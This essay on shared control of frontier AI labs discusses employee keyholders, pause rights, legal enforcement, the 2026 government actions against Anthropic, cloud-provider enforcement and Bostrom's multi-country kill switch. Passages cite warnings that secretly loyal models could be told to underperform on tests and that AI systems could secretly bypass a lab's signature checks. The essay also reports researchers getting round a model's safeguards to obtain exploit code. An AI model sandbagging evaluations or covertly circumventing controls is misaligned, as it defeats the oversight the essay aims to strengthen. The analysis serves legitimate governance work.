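Employees have sometimes persuaded their leaders to give up profitable work. In 2018 Google dropped a military contract after its staff protested. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and a research scientist at Google DeepMind tried to stop Google from agreeing. By his own account, he thought Google could do without 100 ordinary researchers but not without a few stars, so he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose such a deal.

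Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. The brief reportedly made some officials more hesitant to rely on Google. More than 600 employees later asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified AI contracts, but Google signed one in April. The scientist resigned and knew of only one other person who left over the deal. Dean left in August, though no public evidence connects his departure to the deal.

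The 600 employees were a tiny share of Google's workforce, and their letter made a request rather than a threat. No company was offering all of them jobs. OpenAI's staff won because nearly all of them were willing to leave at once and another company would hire them. People who want to slow a lab down will rarely have that leverage, because they are usually a minority and their demands cost their colleagues money. This is a good argument for giving some of them formal keys, which would let a few people stop a run without persuading everyone else.

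The scientist had also written a proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, under which the company's chief scientist would appoint a seven-person review body. At least four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. They would check contracts for uses such as targeting people without proper human control. A review would normally take up to ten working days, and the body could extend it by ten more.

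The body could object to a contract but not block it. The chief scientist or chief executive could go ahead after explaining why in writing. The company's AI employees would learn from an annual report how many times leaders had overruled the body. To change the body's structure, leaders would have to give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved objections. An employee working on a contract could ask whether leaders had overruled an objection to it, and could then refuse to continue.

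In the earlier inequality, this would raise p, the chance that others notice, but add little to K, the difficulty of retaking control. The increase in p would be small because the report would come out once a year and go only to employees. The company's lawyers would also treat the body's deliberations as privileged, so outsiders would have trouble obtaining them.

The review body's one real veto would be over removing or altering the systems that monitor how customers use the models. A lab could likewise give its keyholders a veto over changes to its scheduler.

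Google never adopted the proposal. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, told the scientist to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but the scientist never received an evaluation.

### Letting any engineer start a pause

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The proposal is for a project run by the US government, but the procedure could also work at a private lab:

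1. An engineer who suspects an extreme and imminent danger tells a designated senior colleague, who must stop the run. This colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the engineer explains the decision to the teams that monitor risk and compliance.
3. If they find the concern credible, they pass it to the project's board and a senior government official within a few more hours.
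4. The board decides whether to resume. To restart, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.

Factories and construction sites have similar rules. At Toyota, anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it. Toyota's managers want workers to do this because undetected defects cost the company money, but a lab's leaders may not want an engineer to stop a run over an ambiguous test.

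A saboteur could abuse this power by pretending to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting engineers only request a pause, which another team would quickly review, but points out that some dangers might develop too fast for that. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. An idle hour at Tarn's site A costs about $600,000 in unused hardware. If 500 engineers each stopped the site for an hour once every five years, Tarn would lose about 100 hours a year, only slightly more than four days, at a cost of roughly $58 million.

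The harder problem for a private lab is who decides whether to restart a paused run. In the government project, Congress would give the board legal authority over such decisions. If Tarn's chief executive could order the run to resume, an engineer's pause would achieve little except to draw attention to the engineer. A pause would be much more useful if restarting required the keyholders' signatures. The engineers would then supply the speed and knowledge that a panel drawn by lot lacks, and the panel would keep managers from overruling them.

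A careless lab would probably not accept any of this. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from Redwood Research, imagines a rushed AI company where only ten employees take seriously the risk that AI systems will act against people's wishes. They have little influence, and the company keeps them only as long as that is easier than firing them. Their safety measures can therefore use only a little of the company's compute, perhaps 3%, and the company would cancel any that made other people's work harder.

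Some readers of the essay thought even this was optimistic. One argued that almost every useful safety measure disturbs other people's work, and that the ten might get only 0.3% of the compute. Others warned that the company might keep information from the ten, stop hiring people like them, or move its most important work into a small secret project.

The ten could not introduce a veto over training runs themselves, because it would disrupt everyone's work. The essay recommends preparing measures that take few resources and that such a group could use, which is sensible for a lab that is already careless. But shared control has to start earlier, while the leaders still want to bind themselves, and stay in place if they change their minds.

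### Protecting keyholders who refuse

A keyholder who refuses consent may still have to work for the people who asked for it. Fixed terms help, especially if nobody can serve twice, because a keyholder hoping for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides. The review body proposed for Google would have staggered two-year terms, so that leaders could not replace all the members at once. Serving on it could not count against members in decisions about pay or promotion, and they could spend at least a fifth of their working time on it.

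But the chief scientist could remove a member by giving a written explanation. German law protects works council members better. An employer can generally dismiss them during their term only for serious misconduct, and only if the works council or a labor court agrees. Tarn could similarly promise not to dismiss, demote or reassign a keyholder during their term or for a few years afterward without an outside arbitrator's consent.

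Keyholders also need pay that does not depend on the share price. If a Tarn engineer owned $10 million in company stock, and refusing consent led to a long pause that cut the price by 5%, the engineer would lose $500,000. Tarn could buy the shares when the engineer became a keyholder and pay a fixed salary instead. Buying out five such engineers would cost $50 million, about as much as three or four idle days at site A, and Tarn would own the shares. Tarn would also have to promise not to give them new stock for some years after their terms ended, or they would still gain by keeping the price up. They would still not be fully independent, because their friends at work would own shares.

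Whistleblower law gives keyholders only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. A guard or a randomly chosen engineer might not qualify, and refusing to sign is different from disclosing information, which is what the act protects.

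Another California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. Because the 2026 act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, this protection might cover a keyholder who refuses to help break one. But a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so leaders could remove much of the keyholder's protection by rewriting the framework.

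Federal law also gives workers only limited protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1980 case that established workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but this right covers only their own work, not halting a whole project. A separate law protects employees of government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which may be hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Tarn's keyholders would therefore need explicit rights in their contracts.

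### If AI replaces the staff

All these protections are easier to win and defend while a lab needs its employees, but that need may not last. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to obey unethical orders has long limited what rulers can do. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group.

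The paper is mainly about seizing control of a country, but it also applies its argument to AI companies. Today, researchers need access to powerful models to do their jobs. If AI systems could do the research, leaders could replace the researchers and might become the only people with access to the best models. In that case, nobody else could slow the work down or reveal what was happening. The paper assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and it does not claim that AI systems will obey leaders by default.

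If AI could have done the work of OpenAI's staff in 2023, their threat to leave would have been empty. That would have helped the board against Altman, but it would also help a reckless chief executive against worried employees. In either case, power would move from the staff to whoever controls the computers.

A formal key could preserve part of the employees' check on the company's leaders, because employees could use it even if the company no longer needed their labor. An engineer whose job an AI system has taken over can still refuse to sign. This fits the paper's recommendation that employees keep their influence over AI development even after a company could replace them.

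However, a key is also easier to get around in an automated lab. Leaders today need engineers' help to bypass a signature check, and those engineers may refuse or tell others. An AI system might do it secretly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help anyone circumvent a lab's security, recording how staff use them, and designing the security to withstand even senior executives. They also want different teams of people to control different stages of development after the work is automated.

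Keyholders would also have trouble knowing what they were approving. The paper warns that leaders could tell a secretly loyal model to perform badly on tests. If other AI systems wrote the test reports, keyholders might unknowingly approve a run they should have stopped. Even testers whom the keyholders trusted would need AI tools that the lab's leaders did not control.

A lab with very few employees might not have enough people to fill a panel by lot, and dismissing a keyholder would cause less outcry. Tarn could keep former employees in the pool and pay them to stay informed. It could also fix the number of keyholders in its charter so that the number doesn't shrink with the workforce. Staff should ask for these terms before automation goes much further, because leaders will have less reason to agree once they can run the lab without them.

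### Bribery and abuse

A keyholder's consent could be worth a lot of money. If Tarn's leaders expected to gain $3 billion from a run, they could offer four keyholders $50 million each and spend less than 7% of the gain. An outright bribe would be risky because any of the four could report it. A promotion or a large bonus after the keyholder's term ended would be safer for the leaders and much harder to prove as bribery.

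The Google DeepMind scientist had a similar worry when he planned his campaign. He thought that if several senior people threatened to resign together, the chief executive could offer a few of them $15 million to stay. The others would not know who was still committed and might give up.

Employee representatives who are protected from dismissal can still be corrupted. In 2007 a German court convicted Peter Hartz, Volkswagen's former personnel chief, over illegal payments that included nearly €2 million in bonuses for the head of the company's works council, whom German law had made hard to dismiss.

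Secret votes would make bribery harder, because a briber could not check whether a keyholder had voted as promised. Some threshold signature schemes allow secret votes, since the finished signature does not show who took part. But secrecy would also hide a keyholder who had taken a bribe, and would make it harder to require written reasons. Choosing keyholders by lot shortly before each major decision would give a briber less time to act, but would also leave the keyholders less time to study the evidence.

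Keyholders could also profit from refusing. A rival might pay them to delay Tarn, or they might bet against Tarn's shares before announcing a pause. Tarn should therefore forbid them to trade shares in Tarn or its rivals, and require them to wait before joining a competitor.

A keyholder might also misuse the power for a cause they sincerely believe in. If OpenAI's staff had held the power to shut down its machines in 2023, they could have kept them off until the board resigned. With the same power, Google's employees could have halted training to protest a military contract, even if the run broke no safety commitment. Some people would welcome that, but a lab's leaders would be unlikely to keep a scheme that let employees stop the lab's work over any disagreement.

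As a safeguard, a staff refusal could expire after three days unless reviewers from outside the company agreed that the trigger applied. At site A, an unjustified refusal would then waste about $42 million worth of hardware, but employees could not use a prolonged refusal to force concessions from the company. The reviewers would need to be on call, because if they failed to answer in time, Tarn's leaders could restart a run that staff had good reason to stop.

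## Could the host country's police and regulators hold control?

An employee who holds a key can refuse to sign, but cannot physically stop the chief executive from sending someone to cut the lock. Police officers could stop that person, and defying them is a crime, so their involvement would add a great deal to K, the difficulty of retaking control in the earlier inequality. However, police enforce laws and court orders, and a company's promise is neither. If Tarn's leaders abandoned a promise to pause and an engineer called the police, the police would probably treat it as a civil matter and not intervene.

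A safety commitment therefore needs some legal backing before the state will use force to uphold it. The table lists four ways to provide it, with rough guesses at the times.

| Route | Who notices the breach | Who decides | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate owner reports trespass | The owner or its guards | The owner, then the officer who responds | Local police | Minutes to hours if the facts are plain; weeks if the lab claims a right to be there |
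| A court orders performance | Anyone entitled to sue, if someone tells them | A judge | The lab, under threat of contempt; marshals or a sheriff if it refuses | Days for an emergency order; months for a full ruling |
| A license contains the commitment | The regulator, through reports and inspections | The regulator | The lab's own operators, under threat of prosecution | Hours if the license sets a deadline; otherwise days or weeks |
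| A statute stations officers on site | The officers, if they know what is running | The officers or their superiors | The officers | Minutes |

### From a promise to an enforceable duty

Suppose a separate owner leases site A to Tarn and opens the circuit breakers on day 40. Tarn's technicians arrive to close them. If the breakers are in a room that Tarn leases, the police will probably treat this as a dispute between landlord and tenant and tell both sides to go to court. If the owner kept that room out of the lease, the technicians are trespassing and the police can remove them. The owner should therefore lease out the computing halls and keep the breaker room. Trespass law doesn't cover an engineer who restarts a job remotely. Unauthorized access to a computer is a separate crime, but investigations usually take months. Calling the police therefore helps protect a stop that the owner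 has already carried out, but does little to start one.

A court order can also bind the remote engineer. In an emergency, a federal judge can forbid an action for up to 14 days without hearing from the other side, and can usually extend the order once. Most companies obey court orders, but if Tarn ignored an order to shut down, the judge could appoint someone else to open the breakers at Tarn's expense.

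Someone who wins a court order still can't count on the police to enforce it. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Colorado woman whose estranged husband had taken their three daughters in breach of a restraining order. State law directed officers to enforce such orders, but the town's police did nothing for hours, and he killed the girls. The court held that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order. A nonprofit with an order against a data center would probably have no stronger claim to enforcement.

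Licensing is the most promising of the four routes, because it can make a company's own promise legally binding. For example, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States proposes technical specifications, which include operating limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes them part of the license, and the company can't change them without the NRC's approval. If the plant goes outside a limit, the specifications often require its operators to fix the problem or begin shutting down within a few hours, without anyone having to win a lawsuit first.

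An AI license could use the same design. Tarn would propose its own trigger for a pause and would then need the regulator's consent to change it. Anthropic's leaders needed no outsider's consent to drop their pause pledge in February 2026. But a reactor's limits are mostly on quantities that instruments can measure, such as pressure and temperature. Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a regulator would have the same difficulty.

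### What an officer on site may stop

Customs officers have long shared locks with private companies. Importers keep goods in a bonded warehouse until they pay duty on them, and American law gives a customs officer and the warehouse's proprietor joint custody of the goods. Traditionally each put a lock on the door, so neither could open it alone. The officer could keep a barrel of whisky from leaving until someone had paid the duty, but had no say over the rest of the proprietor's business.

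The officer also didn't need to know anything about whisky, because the job was to check that the paperwork showed someone had paid. A police officer with a lock on Tarn's breakers could do a similar job. The officer would check that four of the five keyholders had signed a permission to run, and leave the keyholders to judge the test results.

American and British customs services largely replaced resident officers with audits in the early 1980s. Audits are cheaper and can recover unpaid duty years later, but they can't undo a training run, so a data center would need resident officers. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people. Epoch AI lists at most 17 sites for any lab, so two posts at each site would take 170 officers. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $34 million a year, less than the cost of three idle days at Tarn's site A.

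Armed police at a sensitive site normally protect the operator from outsiders, whereas keyholders at a lab would have to restrain the operator. Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary, for example, guards civil nuclear sites and nuclear material in transit, and is funded mostly by the companies that run the sites. Its officers can arrest an intruder or stop someone from carrying material out, but they can't order a reactor to shut down. A separate regulator handles that. A 2023 law lets the force guard other kinds of sites when ministers agree that national security requires it, so Britain might be able to post these officers at a data center without new legislation, though they would still need someone to tell them when to keep the machines off.

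The NRC's resident inspectors are closer to what a lab would need. The agency generally keeps at least two at every operating nuclear plant. They work there daily, can go almost anywhere unannounced and must move on after several years so they don't get too close to the staff. An inspector who sees something dangerous can't turn the reactor off, but can call superiors who can order an immediate shutdown. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. It ordered the plant shut, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

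An inspector can't help much if the agency hesitates to act. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks around the top of the reactor. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed in large part to spare the owner expense. A regulator who had to idle a $26 billion data center over an ambiguous test would be tempted to delay for the same reason.

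### What governments could do to a lab in late 2026

No major government stations officers at a frontier lab's data centers for this purpose, and most existing legal powers were not designed to stop a training run. A fine takes money from a lab after a breach. A market ban keeps the lab from selling a model, but the lab can still train the model and use it internally. Only an order to halt computation would stop Tarn's run on day 40.

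| Authority | Fine | Bar from the market | Halt computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU | No general power |
| California, under its 2026 frontier AI law | Up to $1 million per violation | No express power | No express power |
| New York, under the RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No express power | No express power |
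| US Commerce Department, under export controls | Yes, with prison for willful violations | In effect, by forbidding foreign access | Not directly |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and call on a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine developers that refuse. Developers of the largest models must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training compute, so officials may hear about a run before it finishes. But the EU's AI Act exempts research and development on models before they reach the market. And most frontier data centers are in the United States, where the Commission can't send anyone to shut off the power.

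Fines have the same weakness as contract damages, since leaders may expect to gain more from a breach than they would pay. If Tarn had annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, and California's would be negligible. California's law can do more to expose a breach than to punish it, because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which raises p, the chance that others notice.

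No federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with the labs. When officials wanted to compel a lab in 2026, they turned to laws Congress had written for other purposes.

### How Washington took two models offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

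The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described a weakness that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor, already known and within reach of other public models.

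At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were down worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic complained that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

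Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal forum Just Security. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible, but said nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

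Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but covered foreigners from every country. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner also counts as an export only if it reveals the technology, and Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, but the department's rules have not usually treated a merely possible leak as an export. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on these grounds on June 23.

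Negotiation ended the dispute before the courts settled the question. On June 26 Commerce sent a letter allowing a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, the letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit that had worried officials. The company still promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to provide computing capacity for government tests.

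The episode left officials with an informal power to approve models. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI agreed to release its new GPT-5.6 Sol model first to partners the administration had approved (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI added that this kind of oversight shouldn't become the long-term norm.

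A government can thus make a frontier lab withdraw a model in less than seven hours without sending an officer to a data center. But Commerce restricted who could use the models and did not restrict the chips, so if Anthropic had been training a more dangerous model that week, its American employees could have continued. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, because officials enforce them by tracking goods. A data center's breakers are such a chokepoint, and an officer who controlled them could stop a training run that a letter about foreign users would not.

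The government also decided for itself when to step in, acting on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing capacity, rather than on any threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should write a licensing law with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic objected to this use of the power, but it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

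### How a lab's own limits became a security risk

In the other case, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. It later demanded the right to put them to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on two of these, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the negotiations failed.

On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The government used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designations allowed the government to bar contractors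 and subcontractors from using Anthropic's products in work for the government. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary injunction on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But the D.C. Circuit refused one in April, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war.

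On August 27 Lin made her injunction permanent, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it (Huamani, 2026). She pointed out that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were still discussing its newest model for sensitive work, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. The department can still choose another supplier by lawful means, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

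On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through how it trained its models, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude would "fail to engage". The majority did not require malice by Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor now had to accept the secretary's demands or risk the designation.

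The designation still stood in late November. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

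The majority's reasoning is more troubling for shared control than the penalty is. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains that the statute, as the majority reads it, covers a supplier who could limit functions that the government considers necessary. Keyholders are given keys so that they can limit what a lab's machines do. If Tarn served the Pentagon from site A and gave outsiders a lock on the breakers, the Pentagon could argue that Tarn had become a supply-chain risk, and the argument would get stronger as the lock became harder to bypass.

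Tarn could reduce this risk by serving military customers from separate machines that the keyholders could not stop. It would give up little by doing so if its commitment covered only new training runs. But the Pentagon might also object because it wants the next model quickly, and separate machines would not resolve that.

### Would officials enforce the promise?

Officials' lack of technical expertise is the easier problem to solve. Few police officers could tell a training run from a test, and a lab may pay one top researcher more than a regulator could pay a whole team of inspectors. But with a customs-style lock, the officer on site only needs to recognize a valid permission, and independent testers can advise the people who grant it. Government testers already examine frontier models. CAISI, for example, tested Fable's old and new safeguards in June.

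Political control is harder to deal with. US marshals, who enforce federal court orders, work for the Justice Department, and Commerce Department officials also answer to the president. If Tarn's leaders wanted to restart a run and the president agreed, the administration could order the officers to open the lock. The president might sincerely fear that a rival country would otherwise get ahead. Officials could also classify the decision, which would give Tarn's leaders a legal reason not to tell anyone. A key held by the police could then lower p. The June letter to Anthropic was also private, and outsiders could examine its legal basis only after Bloomberg published it.

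Congress has often tried to protect regulators from this kind of pressure by giving them fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissing them. By law, the president may remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without publicly giving any of those reasons. In several cases that year, the Supreme Court let Trump remove officials with similar protections at other agencies while their lawsuits continued. An independent AI regulator would still be better than an ordinary department, since dismissing its head would attract attention, but it might not be able to resist a determined president.

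State governments offer another kind of independence. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government can't order state or local officers to carry out a federal program. If a state law put state police at site A, the president could not simply order them to unlock the breakers. But Congress could override the state law, and federal agents acting under a valid federal order could open the lock themselves, although the conflict would be hard to hide. A state also has reasons to be lenient, because a large data center brings in tax revenue and its owner could expand somewhere else.

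### When the guardian takes the machines

A government that already had officers at the gate and a lock on the breakers could take over a lab's compute much more easily than one that had to force its way in. American presidents have seized factories before. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled on June 2 that Truman had no authority to do this, and the companies got their mills back.

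The steel companies won in 55 days, which was very fast for a case that went to the Supreme Court. But if a government seized site A on day 40 of Tarn's 100-day training run and kept Tarn's engineers at work, an equally fast ruling would come on day 95. The court could return the building, but it would have trouble ensuring that officials didn't keep a copy of the model's weights. A president might also avoid Truman's mistake by relying on a statute. The Defense Production Act, for example, already lets the president make companies put defense orders ahead of other orders.

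Giving the police a lock on the data center would make it easier for the government to seize. A government with an army can take the building without the lab's permission, but officers who work on site also learn the layout, get to know the staff and could hold the building before anyone had time to object. To limit what the government would gain, Tarn should keep its administrator accounts and decryption keys away from the police, and split the keys among people whom no single government can easily compel. Officers who control only the gate and the breakers can stop the machines but not use them.

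The law that stationed the officers could also prevent them from imposing a stop for their own reasons. For example, it could let them keep site A off only after the keyholders refuse consent, and for at most three days unless a judge finds that the trigger applies. A hostile official would then need the keyholders' help to begin a stop and a judge's to extend it past three days. By contrast, the double veto that Nick Bostrom has discussed would let the host government refuse consent on its own authority.

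Judges would have to act much faster than they did for Anthropic, which waited about three weeks for its first injunction and almost six months for the final one. A law could require a judge with technical advisers and access to secret evidence to hold a hearing within 72 hours. The judge should also have to publish at least the outcome. If the government then ordered its officers to ignore the ruling, Tarn would have little physical defense, but officials could no longer present their actions as enforcing Tarn's promise.

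## Could cloud providers, foreign hosts or independent bodies hold control?

A president can order federal officers to unlock site A, but can't order another country's police to do so, and would need a legal basis to instruct a cloud company or a nonprofit. Outside keyholders could therefore resist political pressure that domestic police might not. Cloud companies are the easiest to start with because they can already switch off the machines they rent out.

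### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as they already use banks and airlines. A bank has to know its customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. A cloud company would record how much compute each customer uses, check some of what customers claim about that use, and cut off those who break the rules. It would also help protect customers' models from theft.

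A provider already has billing records and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to develop tools that distinguish a large training run from a model serving users and measure how much compute the run has used. Without access to the lab's code and data, though, a provider can't tell what a model is learning from or whether the lab ran a particular safety test. Further research might allow labs to prove such facts without revealing anything else.

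Even this limited view would help against one of Tarn's ways around a keyholder, restarting the stopped run at site B and blaming an outage for the reduced service. Customers might believe the excuse, but the provider could notice 200,000 H100 equivalents switching from serving customers to training. If the keyholders had told the provider that Tarn had no permission to train there, Tarn could no longer restart the run quietly.

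Tarn could try to disguise the run, and Heim and colleagues list evasion among the unsolved problems. Training has probably become harder to distinguish from answering customers since they wrote, because labs now do much of their training by having a model produce answers and grading them. Producing those answers uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers. The total amount of compute is harder to disguise, but a provider can't tell from the total alone what the machines are doing.

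### Why a provider should not be the judge

Heim and colleagues describe a scheme in which a provider that finds a violation reports the customer to a regulator or restricts its access to compute, and the regulator can then investigate. The law defines what counts as a violation. Their American case study was a 2023 executive order that asked providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A provider is therefore obliged to enforce a domestic lab's voluntary promise only if the two write it into their contract. Even then, a provider that ignored a breach of Tarn's promise would lose nothing unless the contract also set a penalty for doing so, whereas a bank that ignores money laundering can expect a fine.

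The provider would have money at stake too. At the hardware cost assumed earlier, site B costs about $1.8 billion a year, so a five-year contract would have to bring in nearly $9 billion to cover that cost. A provider that stopped Tarn's run would risk losing the next contract to enforce a promise Tarn had made to others. Tarn's threat to leave would be weaker if it had no other provider to move to, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. But a provider that expects years of growing orders will still want to keep its customer happy.

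If the provider has invested in Tarn, it has another reason not to stop the run. If it owned 10% of a lab worth $500 billion, a pause that cut the lab's value by 5% would cost it $2.5 billion. If it also develops its own models, it would gain from Tarn's delay, so it might be too quick to stop a harmless run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all both investors in Anthropic and competitors to it, and nobody outside those companies can know which interest would guide their decision on a given day. A provider may also take sides in a lab's internal disputes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

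A provider's conflicting interests matter much less if it only carries out other people's decisions. Tarn's contract with each provider could require it to suspend any large training run within an hour of receiving a valid notice from three of the five keyholders. The contract should bar Tarn from suing a provider that obeys such a notice, and require a provider that ignores one to pay a third party. Tarn would also have to keep paying rent during the suspension, so that the provider lost nothing by obeying. All of Tarn's suppliers would need the same terms.

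This arrangement would not help at site A, which Tarn owns, and it would help little at a company like Google, which is its own cloud provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such companies' internal use, so that they can't avoid the rules by not counting themselves as customers. A regulator could enforce that, but without one, Google's managers would be responsible for holding themselves to Google's promise.

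### Bostrom's model

Foreign governments have a smaller stake in an American lab's contracts, and they have police forces. The best-known proposal to give them some power over such a lab is in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), a working paper on how the world should organize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

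He suggests that one or more ordinary companies should develop it, with shares that people and governments all over the world can buy. The host government, which he mostly assumes to be the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom thinks this would be fairer than a project owned by one country, since about 96% of people live outside the United States, and more realistic than a new international organization.

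Much of the paper is about making the American promise believable. Investors may fear that the government will seize the company once it becomes immensely valuable or important to national security, and several of his proposals address that fear:

- The company could place a significant part of its data centers in other countries, as far as security allows. The US government would be less tempted to confiscate the company if it knew it couldn't capture those sites.
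- If the United States broke its side of the bargain, another host country might be able to seize the data centers on its territory as a last resort.
- Some number of countries, M, could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to data centers in the United States. The machines would keep running only while at least N of the messages arrived.

In his example of the signed messages, no country can stop the machines alone, but any two-thirds of the countries acting together can halt the machines until they are satisfied that the company is respecting their contractual rights. With nine countries, the machines need messages from at least four to keep running, so six would have to withhold theirs to stop them. This combines the threshold approval described earlier with a deadman's switch.

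Bostrom also describes "a kind of dual veto" between the company and its host government. The government can forbid the company to develop or release a model, and can halt all work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. The company can decline to build something the government wants. He argues that dividing these powers makes an extreme concentration of power less likely than in a state-run project, where one group of officials would hold both.

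### Would it hold leaders to a safety promise?

The double veto fails in the case shared control is meant to address, when Tarn's leaders want to break a promise to pause. They hold the company's veto and won't use it to stop their own run. The government's veto helps only if officials know about the run and want to stop it.

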